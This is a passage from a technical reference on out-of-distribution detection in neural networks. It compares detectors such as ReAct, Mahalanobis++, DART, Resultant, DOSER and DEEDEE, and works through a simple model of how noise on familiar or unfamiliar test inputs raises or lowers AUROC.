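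Later tests show that clipping works better on some networks than on others. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared detectors on 44 ImageNet models and five OOD sets. ReAct reduced the energy score's average FPR95 only from 53.0% to 51.0%. On SwinV2-B, a transformer, it lowered FPR95 from 35.5% to 30.9%. On a ResNet-50 trained with a different recipe from the one Sun and colleagues used, it raised FPR95 from 95.9% to 99.4%, both worse than the 95% that random scores would give. The two papers also used different OOD sets, so the training recipe may not explain the whole difference between their results.

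ASH-S, a later method that removes the smaller activations and amplifies the rest, was even less consistent. Its FPR95 averaged 90.7% across the 44 models, close to chance, but on a ResNet-50 trained by comparing pairs of images, it had the best result of all the methods, at 40.6%.

### Mahalanobis distance and Mahalanobis++

Müller and Hein were mainly interested in a distance score. The Mahalanobis distance, which Denouden and colleagues added to an autoencoder's error, can also use a classifier's features. The detector computes the average features $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for the spread around those averages. It then takes the squared distance to the nearest class:

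$$S(x) = \min_c \, (\phi(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x) - \mu_c) .$$

In many models, inputs with small feature norms received low distance scores even when they were OOD, although a distance should detect unfamiliar inputs whether their activations are too weak or too strong.

For example, suppose two classes have average features of (4, 0) and (0, 4), and $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, so the score is the ordinary squared distance. A familiar input with a strong response, (8, 0.5), has a squared distance of 16.25 from the first class average. An unfamiliar input with a weak response, (1, 1), has a squared distance of 10 from both averages. The detector therefore rates the familiar input as more likely to be out-of-distribution, even though the unfamiliar one points midway between the two classes.

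The score assumes that the features in every class follow a bell curve with the same covariance. In the 1,024 dimensions of SwinV2-B's features, such a distribution would produce vectors of nearly equal length within each class. Müller and Hein found that the actual lengths varied greatly, both within and between classes. To test the effect on detection, they changed the lengths of OOD inputs' feature vectors and found that longer vectors made the inputs easier to detect and shorter ones made them harder.

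Their method, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its norm before computing the averages, the covariance and the distance:

$$\hat{\phi}(x) = \frac{\phi(x)}{\lVert \phi(x) \rVert} .$$

In the example, the class averages become approximately (1, 0) and (0, 1). The familiar input becomes (0.998, 0.062), at a squared distance of 0.004 from the first class average. The unfamiliar input becomes (0.707, 0.707), at a squared distance of 0.59, so it now correctly ranks as farther away. Zhou's correction for autoencoders that rebuild activations also divides by the feature norm, for much the same reason.

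Normalisation lowered SwinV2-B's FPR95 from 58.2% to 31.3% on NINCO, a set of photographs that researchers checked to remove any ImageNet classes. Across all 44 models and five OOD sets, it lowered the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%. The ResNet-50 trained on pairs of images improved the most, from 95.5% to 44.5%.

Normalisation also helped with very simple images. A plain black image has no edges or textures to activate the network, so its features tend to be small, and a detector using the original distance can accept it as familiar. Müller and Hein ran 17 tests with artificial images like this one, and counted a detector as failing a test if it accepted at least 10% of the images. The detector using the original distance failed 10 tests with SwinV2-B and 14 with a version of CLIP, while Mahalanobis++ failed none with either model.

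Three of the 44 models did not benefit from normalisation. Two were vision transformers whose training combined particular forms of data augmentation and regularisation. Their feature norms already varied about as much as the bell-curve assumption predicts, so there was little to correct. Normalisation raised their average FPR95 by almost three percentage points. The third was the ResNet-50 on which ReAct had also failed.

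Müller and Hein also dispute that OOD inputs generally have smaller feature norms. They attribute much of the earlier evidence for this rule to simple networks with unusually long training. Mahalanobis++ doesn't rely on the rule, but it discards whatever information the norm contains. In the two-class example, the features (0.5, 0.03) are far weaker than the class average of (4, 0), but they point in almost the same direction, so their normalised score is only 0.004. Feature directions are also sometimes too similar to separate the inputs. On SSB-hard, a set of classes that closely resemble ImageNet's, Mahalanobis++ with SwinV2-B accepted 62.0% of OOD images, while the energy score accepted 47.8%.

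## Why can more test noise make detection either better or worse?

Researchers who add noise to test inputs sometimes report better detection and sometimes worse. The result depends largely on which inputs carry the noise, because AUROC compares the scores of two groups and noise can raise the scores of either. Suppose a detector for a wildlife camera learned from sharp pictures of local animals. Its developers could test the effect of noise in three ways:

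- **Design A:** noisy copies of ID pictures are the OOD inputs. The operator wants to know when the camera's sensor is failing.
- **Design B:** ID and OOD pictures carry equal noise. Every picture taken at dusk is grainy, and the operator wants to find unfamiliar species among them.
- **Design C:** only the ID pictures carry noise, and the detector should accept them. An old camera takes grainy pictures of local animals, while a new one takes sharp pictures of unfamiliar species.

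### A model of the squared residual

One small model reproduces all three results. The residual is the part of an input that a method such as PCA fails to reconstruct. Suppose the residual has $k = 100$ independent components $r_i$, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1 for clean ID inputs. The detection score is the residual's squared length, $S = \sum_i r_i^2$.

OOD inputs vary in the same way, but each component is shifted by a fixed amount $d_i$. The squared shifts sum to $\delta^2 = 50$. Test noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ raises the variance of each component from 1 to $v = 1 + \sigma^2$.

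If $e_i$ is the random part of a component, its square is

$$r_i^2 = (d_i + e_i)^2 = d_i^2 + 2 d_i e_i + e_i^2 .$$

The average of this is $d_i^2 + v$. The middle term has variance $4 v d_i^2$, the last has variance $2v^2$, and the two are uncorrelated. Adding up all the components gives

$$\text{mean}(S) = kv + \delta^2 , \qquad \text{variance}(S) = 2kv^2 + 4v\delta^2 ,$$

with $\delta^2 = 0$ for ID inputs. Because $S$ is a sum of 100 independent terms, it roughly follows a normal distribution, and so does the difference between a random OOD score and a random ID score. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

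$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\left( \frac{\text{mean}_{\text{OOD}} - \text{mean}_{\text{ID}}}{\sqrt{\text{variance}_{\text{OOD}} + \text{variance}_{\text{ID}}}} \right) .$$

$\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal value falls below $x$. Without noise, ID scores have mean 100 and variance 200, and OOD scores have mean 150 and variance 400. The AUROC is therefore $\Phi(50/\sqrt{600}) = \Phi(2.04) = 0.98$.

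Each design puts different means and variances into the formula:

| Design | Inputs that carry noise | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| A | Copies of ID inputs, treated as OOD | $\Phi\left(k\sigma^2 / \sqrt{2k + 2kv^2}\right)$ |
| B | ID and OOD | $\Phi\left(\delta^2 / \sqrt{4kv^2 + 4v\delta^2}\right)$ |
| C | ID only | $\Phi\left((\delta^2 - k\sigma^2) / \sqrt{2k + 4\delta^2 + 2kv^2}\right)$ |

These are the results for increasing noise:

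| σ | Design A | Design B | Design C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 1 | above 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.07 |
| 2 | above 0.99 | 0.68 | below 0.01 |
| 3 | above 0.99 | 0.60 | below 0.01 |

All figures from this model are calculations made for this reference, not experimental results. The normal approximation changes the AUROCs in the table by less than 0.01.

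### Design A: noise as the thing to detect

In design A, noise raises the average OOD score by $100\sigma^2$. At σ = 0.25 the increase is only 6.25, less than half the standard deviation of 14 among clean ID scores. At σ = 1 the increase is 100, and the ID and OOD scores barely overlap.

*Resultant* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a curve of this shape. A variational autoencoder, which also estimates likelihood, was trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with noisy copies of the photographs as OOD inputs. The AUROC of its negative log-likelihood rose from 0.50 without noise to 0.943 at a noise level of 0.1 and 0.992 at 0.2. A detector can also be so sensitive that its AUROC is already at the maximum at the lowest noise level tested. In *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024), a normalizing flow reached an AUROC of 1.00 at all five severities of Gaussian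 noise in *CIFAR-10-C*, a standard set of corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs.

The rise in design A occurs only when the corruption makes the residual larger. Noise does this by adding detail that is hard to rebuild, but fog or a loss of contrast removes detail. If a corruption halves the variance of every component in the model, the average score falls from 100 to 50, so the corrupted inputs appear more normal than the clean ones and the AUROC drops below 0.01.

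Li, Wang and colleagues found an extreme case of this with images of a single constant colour. Their autoencoder assigned nearly all of them a higher likelihood than real CIFAR-10 photographs, so its AUROC was almost 0. In *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), several detectors likewise performed at or below chance on some CIFAR-10-C corruptions. The paper's method, SITN, did best on average but scored only 0.6 on altered contrast.

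A corruption that removes detail can still become easier to detect as it gets more severe. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) reports that AUROC rose with the severity of motion blur. Its detectors used a classifier's response to the image, and that response can become more unusual even as the image becomes easier to reconstruct.

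### Design B: noise on every input

In design B, noise raises the average ID and OOD scores equally, so the gap between them stays at 50. But the scores within each group spread out. The standard deviation of ID scores rises from 14 without noise to 141 at σ = 3, which makes a gap of 50 hard to detect. AUROC falls towards 0.5 but cannot fall below it, because the OOD average is always higher. The higher scores also cause false alarms at a fixed threshold, even while AUROC is still good.

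The noise makes the displacement hard to detect with this score, but another score might still detect it. The squared length includes noise from all 100 components, although the displacement lies along only one direction. If that direction were known, measuring each residual along it would give an AUROC of $\Phi(\sqrt{\delta^2/2v})$. At σ = 3 this is 0.94, compared with 0.60 for the squared length.

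*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea in a detector called DART. Unlabelled test images arrive in batches, and DART splits the first batch into likely ID and likely OOD images by softmax confidence. It averages the features of each group, then scores later images by their relative distance to the two averages. It updates the averages with every batch, so the direction between them can shift as the weather or the sensor changes.

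They tested DART and 19 other detectors on ImageNet and five OOD sets. In the corrupted version, both ID and OOD images had the same corruption at its highest severity, and the results average 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital distortion:

| Detector | AUROC, clean | AUROC, corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.869 | 0.728 |
| Energy | 0.855 | 0.762 |
| ViM | 0.876 | 0.303 |
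| Mahalanobis distance, one layer | 0.806 | 0.263 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.905 | 0.620 |
| DART | 0.961 | 0.891 |

DART's lead depends partly on the test conditions. Half the images in each batch were OOD and normally came from a single dataset, so their average was easy to locate. When the researchers mixed all five OOD sets, DART's AUROC on clean images fell to 0.681.

ViM and the Mahalanobis distance fell far below 0.5, which cannot happen under design B in the residual model. This is surprising for ViM, whose score includes a residual, the part of the features outside the main directions of the training data. Lee and colleagues suggest that training-set statistics no longer match the corrupted features.

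The same pixel noise may also disturb the features of ID and OOD inputs by different amounts. Suppose noise raises the variance of each residual component by 1 for ID inputs but only by 0.25 for OOD inputs. The ID average is then 200, the OOD average is 175, and the AUROC is 0.25, close to the results for ViM and the Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis++, which gives every feature vector the same length, did better, which suggests that changes in length caused part of the reversal. The reversal does not always occur. On CIFAR-100 with a different network, ViM's AUROC fell only from 0.756 to 0.629.

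Noise could also help a detector if it disturbs some inputs more than others. *ICONIC-444* (2026) reports a test with five levels of Gaussian noise, from σ = 0.01 to 0.1. Noise generally made detection worse, but at the two highest levels it improved a detector that measures the distance to the nearest training images. This improvement appeared for the OOD categories least like the training data. The paper suggests that noise may add cues that separate the OOD images.

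### Design C: noise on inputs the detector should accept

In design C, noise raises the ID average while the OOD average stays at 150. The gap between them is $50 - 100\sigma^2$, which reaches zero at σ ≈ 0.71, where noise adds as much to an ID input's score as displacement adds to an OOD input's. At σ = 1 the ID average is 200, and an OOD input outranks a noisy ID input in only 7 of 100 pairs. The detector still responds to unfamiliarity, but mostly to unfamiliarity caused by noise, which the operator wants it to ignore.

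Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, produced this reversal by changing the data source instead of adding noise. They trained a classifier on MNIST digits and used printed letters as OOD inputs. When only MNIST digits counted as ID, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.888 and the energy score had 0.997. They then added house numbers and digits from another handwriting dataset to the ID group, since a digit classifier should accept those too. The AUROC fell to 0.325 for softmax confidence and 0.255 for the energy score.

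These averages understate the reversal because 10,000 of the 45,330 ID images were still ordinary MNIST digits. Assuming every image had equal weight, softmax confidence ranked a letter as less familiar than an added digit only about one time in six.

The problem is milder in photograph classifiers. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) collected 31,807 images from 637 classes absent from ImageNet, choosing images that looked as much like ImageNet photographs as possible. They compared these with artistic renditions of ImageNet classes. At similar visual distances from ImageNet, recent detectors reacted more strongly to the renditions than to the new classes. Zooming in on an ostrich left the classifier's label unchanged but shifted the image's rank relative to the new-class images by almost 40% under both ViM and ReAct.

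A detector can reduce the problem by estimating the noise and subtracting it. Suppose the residual model has another 100 components that carry the same noise but no displacement. The detector subtracts their squared length from $S$, so the average ID score is zero at any noise level. At σ = 1, the AUROC in design C rises from 0.07 to 0.86. The subtraction also adds random variation, so without noise the AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.94. The detector also can't detect noise itself after the subtraction, so the AUROC in design A is 0.50.

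Yang, Zhou and Liu's method, SEM, works similarly. It estimates how typical an image's high-level features are, then subtracts how typical its low-level statistics are, such as the average and spread of activations in the first layer. With the added digits in the ID group, SEM reached an AUROC of 0.967 on the printed letters. But when the ID group contained only MNIST digits, its AUROC on photographs of textures was 0.773, compared with 0.993 for softmax confidence. SEM subtracts the low-level statistics, which were the easiest way to recognise a texture.

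Training can also make a classifier less sensitive to changes in appearance. In tests of the same kind on ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues found that data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of its images, improved detection of near-OOD classes but brought no clear improvement for far-OOD classes.

### Where the noise falls

The three curves also depend on how much of the noise reaches the residual. Noise along directions that the model rebuilds leaves the residual unchanged, so design A stays at 0.50 and the other two stay at 0.98. If half the variance of noise with σ = 1 reaches the residual, the results match those for σ = 0.71.

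Noise is easier to detect in more dimensions because its contributions add up. In design A at σ = 0.25, increasing $k$ from 100 to 10,000 raises the AUROC from 0.62 to above 0.99. The results in the other designs depend on the displacement. If $\delta^2$ grows in proportion to $k$, from 50 to 5,000, design B still has an AUROC of 0.99 at σ = 3, while design C goes from near-perfect detection at σ = 0.5 to near-complete reversal at σ = 1. But if $\delta^2$ stays at 50, the AUROC without noise is only 0.60, and design C reverses at σ = 0.07.

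Correlated noise disturbs many pixels together, as when the thickness of fog varies from picture to picture. Suppose noise with the same total variance falls on only 10 of the 100 components. The average scores do not change, but individual scores vary more because fewer independent disturbances average out. With σ = 1 and the displacement spread evenly over all components, the AUROC in design B falls from 0.87 to 0.75. In design C it rises from 0.07 to 0.18, because more of the noisy ID inputs happen to receive little noise.

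Real photographs also vary in ways the model leaves out. For example, grass is harder to reconstruct than clear sky. This variation probably explains why measured curves are less steep than the model's. Li, Wang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.943 at a noise level of 0.1. A version of the model with 3,072 components, fitted to that value, predicts an AUROC above 0.999 at a noise level of 0.2, but their autoencoder reached 0.992.

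### Clipped pixels and noisy training data

The same σ can add different amounts of noise to different pixels, because software usually clips noisy values to the allowed range. A black pixel can only become brighter, so clipping removes about half the squared size of its noise. A mid-grey pixel keeps nearly all of its noise if the noise is moderate.

Suppose the ID inputs in design B are mostly grey photographs and the OOD inputs are white symbols on black. If noise at σ = 1 adds 1 to the variance of each component for ID inputs but only 0.5 for OOD inputs, both average scores are 200 and the AUROC is 0.50 instead of 0.87. Extremely strong noise turns nearly every pixel fully black or fully white, regardless of the original image. This makes the two groups indistinguishable in design B and stops the average score from rising in design A.

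Noise in the training data changes which test inputs are ID. If the ID data contain noise with σ = 0.5, test inputs with the same noise are also ID, and no detector should separate them from the training data. Noise with σ = 1 is still easy to detect, with an AUROC of 0.99. Clean inputs are now out-of-distribution too, but their AUROC is 0.13 because their residuals are smaller than those of the training data. An operator who replaces a noisy sensor with a better one would get no warning from this score. A detector that flags both unusually low and unusually high scores could catch the change.

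### Scores that weaken or saturate

For the feature norm, noise can have the opposite effect. Suppose clean ID features are displaced by 50, OOD features are not displaced, and the detection score is $-S$, so that weak activations count as unfamiliar. Without noise, the AUROC is again 0.98.

If noise halves the length of the ID displacement, the squared length falls from 50 to 12.5. Design A then gives an AUROC of 0.93, because the noisy inputs have weaker activations than the clean ones. Designs B and C both give 0.72, because the OOD features have no displacement for noise to shorten.

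But noise can strengthen activations, as impulse noise did in the age-estimation network that Kang and colleagues tested. If the noise adds random activation with σ = 1 to every feature, design A falls to 0.01, design C rises above 0.99, and design B gives 0.87, as it did for the residual. A detector based on weak activations can therefore miss a failing sensor completely and reliably accept noisy pictures of familiar animals.

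Some scores saturate, or level off, as inputs move farther from the training data. One example is $1 - e^{-S/2}$, which uses the response of a radial basis function unit. In exact arithmetic, saturation does not change the AUROC, because the new score ranks inputs in the same order as $S$. But with 100 components, $S$ is rarely below 60 even for clean ID inputs, so $e^{-S/2}$ is rarely above $e^{-30}$, or about $10^{-13}$. Since $1 - 10^{-13}$ rounds to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, practically every input receives the same score and the AUROC is 0.5 in all three designs. Storing the exponent $S/2$ instead of the final response avoids the problem.

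## What do experiments find as corruption gets stronger?

When noisy copies of familiar inputs are the OOD class, as in design A, AUROC rises with the noise and soon approaches 1. Results are much less regular when noise is added to both groups or when the corruption is not noise. Some detectors then do best at a medium noise level, some rank most inputs in the wrong order, and a few do better on corrupted images than on clean ones.

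### Noisy copies of photographs

The noise tests in *Resultant* measure likelihood at eleven noise levels. Li, Wang and colleagues trained one autoencoder on CIFAR-10 and another on FashionMNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. Both learned only from clean training images. The ID inputs were clean images, and the OOD inputs were copies with Gaussian noise added to every pixel:

$$x_{\text{noisy}} = x + \alpha \varepsilon , \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I) ,$$

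where the noise scale $\alpha$ ran from 0 to 1.

The researchers compared negative log-likelihood with their own score, Resultant, which changes it in two ways. The autoencoder assumes that its latent vectors follow a standard bell curve, and Resultant replaces that curve with a distribution fitted to the training images' latent vectors. Resultant also penalises images that are unusually simple or complex. It measures complexity by breaking an image into simple patterns and counting how many are needed to rebuild the image to a set accuracy. If a typical training image needs 10 patterns, an image that needs 4 and one that needs 16 receive the same penalty.

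| Noise scale | FashionMNIST, likelihood | FashionMNIST, Resultant | CIFAR-10, likelihood | CIFAR-10, Resultant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.920 | 0.997 | 0.943 | 0.985 |
| 0.2 | 0.977 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.999 |
| 0.3 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 0.4 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.6 to 1.0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

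AUROC never falls in any column as noise increases, but most of the rise happens between a noise scale of 0 and the first noisy measurement at 0.1. An operator who wants early warning of a failing sensor needs to know what happens in this range. The residual model from the previous section, fitted to the CIFAR-10 likelihood at 0.1, gives an AUROC of 0.60 near a scale of 0.04 and 0.75 near 0.065. These estimates are rough because the measured curve is less steep than the model's at higher noise.

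Resultant helps most with faint noise, probably because noise quickly makes an image more complex. JPEG versions of the noisy CIFAR-10 images were about 26% larger than the originals at a scale of 0.1 and 65% larger at a scale of 1. (The paper labels this ratio as clean size over noisy size, but it must be the other way round, because noise makes an image harder to compress.)

More extreme inputs are not always easier to detect. In experiments by Li, Wang and colleagues, the likelihood score of an autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10 reached 0.943 for detecting faintly noisy photographs but only 0.718 for detecting random images. An autoencoder trained on CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs, reached 0.999 on random images. Resultant raised the CIFAR-10 autoencoder's result on random images to 0.993.

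### Noisy actions in offline reinforcement learning

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns only from a fixed log of earlier states, actions and rewards, so it can badly overestimate the value of an action that is missing from the log. In *Beyond Penalization*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) developed DOSER, which uses a diffusion model to detect such actions.

The model learns which actions usually accompany each state in the log. To score an action $a$ in state $s$, DOSER uses the same kind of reconstruction error as diffusion detectors for images:

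$$S(s, a) = \lVert a - \hat{a}(a + \sigma_t \varepsilon, s) \rVert .$$

Here $\hat{a}$ is the model's one-step estimate of the original action, and $\sigma_t \varepsilon$ is noise added for scoring, separate from the noise that makes an action OOD.

For the ID data, Wang and colleagues took 5,000 state-action pairs from D4RL, a standard collection of logs from simulated robots. They made an OOD copy of each pair by adding Gaussian noise to the action. They set the threshold at the 99th percentile of ID errors, which flagged 43 of the 5,000 ID actions.

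| Noise scale | AUROC | Noisy actions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.964 | 58.2% |
| 1 | 0.998 | 96.6% |
| 5 | 1.000 | 100% |

At the lowest noise scale, the score ranks nearly all pairs correctly, yet the detector misses 42% of the noisy actions.

The highest noise scale is a weak test of the detector, despite the perfect result, because a simple range check would detect almost all of these actions without a diffusion model. The agent's own actions lie between −1 and 1 because its network ends in a function with that range. Unless something clips the noisy values, noise with a standard deviation of 5 pushes an action component that starts at zero outside this range 84% of the time. If an action has three such components, at least one leaves the range 99.6% of the time. A noise scale of 0.5 is a better test because a component that starts at zero then leaves the range only about 5% of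 the time.

The AUROCs may also be slightly too high because the ID pairs came from the same logs as the training data. Models usually reconstruct data they trained on better than new data from the same source.

Likelihood and reconstruction error produced similar curves in these two studies, and some direct evidence suggests they are related. Wang and colleagues trained a diffusion model on a mixture of four bell curves, for which they could calculate the true likelihood. Across 10,000 points, reconstruction error and negative log-likelihood had a correlation of 0.97. On logs from a simulated running robot, where they estimated the likelihood with a second model, the correlation was 0.78.

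The noise scales in the two studies are not comparable, because pixels and actions have different ranges and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values in which evidence of noise can accumulate, while a robot action has only a few. A scale of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 gave nearly the same AUROC as 0.5 on robot actions.

### Corruption on both familiar and unfamiliar images

Lee and colleagues compared DART with other detectors on a standard ImageNet classifier. They followed design B, applying the same corruptions to ID and OOD images. Their main comparison covers only clean images and the highest of five severities, so it does not show results at the severities in between.

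The averages in the previous section combined the five OOD sets. Separate results for four of them vary widely:

| Detector | ImageNet-O | Places | iNaturalist | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.622 | 0.731 | 0.823 | 0.729 |
| ODIN | 0.599 | 0.837 | 0.880 | 0.839 |
| ViM | 0.540 | 0.257 | 0.189 | 0.293 |
| Mahalanobis distance, one layer | 0.503 | 0.212 | 0.145 | 0.264 |
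| Mahalanobis++ | 0.644 | 0.525 | 0.716 | 0.686 |
| DART | 0.666 | 0.930 | 0.932 | 0.994 |

On iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, a corrupted OOD image got a higher Mahalanobis score than a corrupted ID image in only about one in seven pairs. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC from 0.145 to 0.855, better than softmax confidence. But it would also lower the average AUROC on clean images from 0.806 to 0.194, so an operator would need to know that the images were corrupted before using it.

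The reversal may not always come from the corruption. When Lee and colleagues used a small transformer trained on CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis distance already had an AUROC of 0.356 on clean images, and corruption lowered it only to 0.324.

Corruption did not hurt every detector. GradNorm, which measures the size of a classifier's gradients, improved from an average of 0.573 on clean ImageNet data to 0.774 on corrupted data. ODIN fell only from 0.819 to 0.800, making it the second-best detector on corrupted images, although eleven other detectors had beaten it by at least four points on clean ones. Rankings on clean images can therefore be a poor guide to performance on corrupted ones.

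The CIFAR-100 network was trained differently, using AugMix, which mixes altered copies of each training image. This may have prepared the network better for corruption, which could be one reason ViM's performance fell much less on CIFAR-100 than on ImageNet. DART's average on CIFAR-100 fell from 0.898 to 0.777 on corrupted images. OODD, which keeps a running store of likely OOD features, did better on those images, at 0.836.

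The type of corruption also affects which layers can separate ID from OOD inputs. With CIFAR-100 as ID and scene photographs as OOD, Gaussian noise made the two groups harder to separate in the late layers, while defocus blur did so in the early layers. DART averages its scores over several layers for this reason. Versions that used only one layer sometimes beat the full detector on a particular corruption but failed badly on others.

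Adaptation can make a reversal permanent. Under shot noise, the grain that appears in low light, DART swapped its stored average features for ID and OOD images, and each later batch reinforced the error. Lee and colleagues added a regular check that compares the stored averages with a new softmax split and swaps them back if necessary. Without that check, detection collapsed under shot noise.

Another experiment mixed corruptions within a batch, using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. DART scored 0.939 when the batch mixed clean images with Gaussian-noise images, but 0.996 when it mixed Gaussian noise with snow. More corruption made the task easier for DART, while the score for softmax confidence fell from 0.674 to 0.625. DART may do worse on the mix of clean and noisy images because it divides each batch in two, and the difference between clean and noisy images can interfere with separating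 ID from OOD images.

### Noise levels in control tasks

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, tested a simplified version of DEXTER, the detector that computes statistics over a window of ten states. DEXTER extracts 794 statistics for each sensor, while DEEDEE uses only two. One is the average of the last ten values $x_1, \ldots, x_{10}$. The other measures how close the newest value is to the earlier nine, with the formula of a radial basis function:

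$$k = s \cdot \exp\left( -\frac{1}{\sigma_k^2} \sum_{i=1}^{9} (x_{10} - x_i)^2 \right) ,$$

where $s$ and $\sigma_k$ are constants that set the feature's scale and sensitivity. An isolation forest, which measures how easily random splits separate a point from the training data, turns the two features into a score. Training took about two seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER.

The detectors had to identify correlated noise. DEEDEE can do this without measuring correlation directly. Aljaafari and colleagues leave open why, but a short calculation suggests an answer. If ten noise values are independent and each has a variance of 1, their average has a variance of 0.10 because the values partly cancel. If each value instead has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, they cancel much less, and the variance of the average is 0.73. The same correlation lowers the sum of squared differences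 in the second feature from about 18 to 7. Correlation therefore changes both features even when the strength of the noise stays the same.

The tests come from Nasvytis and colleagues, who added uncorrelated noise to the ID steps and correlated noise of equal strength to the OOD steps. Aljaafari and colleagues mention only an anomaly that begins partway through each episode, so it is not completely clear which steps carried noise in their experiments. Their setup seems to have been the same, because the published scores for PEDM, the detector based on prediction error, average 0.84 in both papers for one-step correlation on Reacher, the simulated robot arm.

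The paper defines noise levels by their effect on the agent. Light noise lowers its total reward by 1%, medium noise by 25% and strong noise by 50%. The table gives the AUROC at light, medium and strong sensor noise:

| Task and correlation | DEEDEE | DEXTER | PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, one step | 0.90, 0.96, 0.93 | 0.81, 0.89, 0.93 | 0.55, 0.60, 0.60 |
| Cartpole, two steps | 0.84, 0.89, 0.87 | 0.85, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.62, 0.51, 0.55 |
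| Reacher, one step | 0.83, 0.87, 0.82 | 0.67, 0.91, 0.97 | 0.81, 0.84, 0.87 |
| Reacher, two steps | 0.78, 0.80, 0.77 | 0.60, 0.63, 0.61 | 0.50, 0.51, 0.50 |

DEEDEE did best at medium noise in every row. A second set of tests added the noise to the state itself, which changed what happened next in the simulation. DEEDEE again did best at medium noise in both Reacher tests, but on Cartpole it did not decline between medium and strong noise. PEDM got steadily worse on Cartpole as this noise grew, falling from 0.66 to 0.63 to 0.59 with one-step correlation.

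Results at the three noise levels are not strictly comparable. Aljaafari and colleagues used a separate agent for each level, optimised for that amount of noise, and fitted the detectors to 45 episodes generated in the same way. A higher noise level therefore changed the agent's behaviour and the training data as well as the test data. If the paper's description is read literally, those training episodes also contained anomalous steps, which would make the detectors score anomalies as more normal.

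The second feature may also contribute to the decline at strong noise, because it approaches zero when differences between values are large. On Cartpole with one-step correlation, a version with only this feature scored 0.70, 0.92 and 0.89 at the three levels, while a version with only the average scored 0.80 at each. Many of these changes are only two or three points and come from 100 test episodes, so some may be due to chance.

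Aljaafari and colleagues found that PEDM scored 0.87 and DEEDEE 0.82 under strong one-step sensor noise on Reacher, although they say that DEEDEE beat PEDM in all twelve sensor-noise tests.

They also tested faults without correlated noise, at a minor and a severe level. On Reacher, the detectors responded to severity in opposite ways:

| Fault on Reacher | PEDM, minor | PEDM, severe | DEXTER, minor | DEXTER, severe |
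|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions scaled | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Random noise on actions | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Constant added to actions | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Altered body mass | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| External force | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.69 |

As faults went from minor to severe, PEDM improved on every fault except altered body mass. DEXTER improved only on altered body mass. DEEDEE did not improve on any fault, and its score fell from 0.73 to 0.65 when the fault scaled the arm's actions.

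### Corruptions other than noise

Turning an image upside down rearranges its pixels without changing their values. Li, Wang and colleagues trained autoencoders on five datasets and used upside-down copies as the OOD inputs. Likelihood reached an AUROC of 0.827 on handwritten digits and 0.742 on celebrity faces, but only 0.504 on house numbers and 0.495 on CIFAR-10. The complexity penalty cannot help here, because an upside-down image is exactly as complex as the original. Their fitted latent distribution raised the AUROC to 0.857 on faces but only to 0.537 on CIFAR-10.

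Loss of contrast can give images more normal scores than the originals. A completely faded photograph is an image of one constant colour, and the likelihood score of the CIFAR-10 autoencoder had an AUROC of almost 0 on such images. With no fading, the AUROC must be 0.5, because the two groups are identical. As fading increases, the AUROC would therefore have to fall from 0.5 towards 0, whereas it rises with increasing noise. This agrees with the weak results for contrast on CIFAR-10-C in *The Signal in the Noise*.

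Resultant's complexity penalty applies to images that are too simple as well as those that are too complex, and it raised the AUROC on constant images to 0.801. Detection also depends on the training data. An autoencoder trained on FashionMNIST reached 0.949 on constant images using likelihood alone.

### Averages across corruptions

DEEDEE's average AUROC in the sensor-noise tests was 0.855, compared with 0.806 for DEXTER. But on Reacher with strong one-step noise, DEXTER scored 0.97 and DEEDEE 0.82, so an operator who expected that fault would choose DEXTER despite its lower average.

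DART's averages may hide a more serious failure. On corrupted iNaturalist images, its AUROC averaged 0.932 and its FPR95 averaged 7.6% over 15 corruptions. That FPR95 is unusually low for that AUROC, since it would be about 32% if the ID and OOD scores followed bell curves of equal spread.

DART's figures could come from near-perfect detection on fourteen corruptions and a complete reversal on the fifteenth. For example, if the AUROC were 0.998 and the FPR95 were 1% on each of the fourteen, and 0 and 100% on the last, the averages would be 0.931 and 7.6%. The results on two sets of scene photographs, Places and SUN, are similar, with an AUROC of 0.930 on both and FPR95s of 8.7% and 8.1%.

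We cannot prove from the averages alone that this happened, since an unusual distribution of scores could give the same numbers. But if it did, a detector with a published AUROC of 0.93 would rank almost every image in the wrong order when used only on the fifteenth corruption, for example with a camera that always worked in low light.

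## How should the alarm threshold be set when data drifts?

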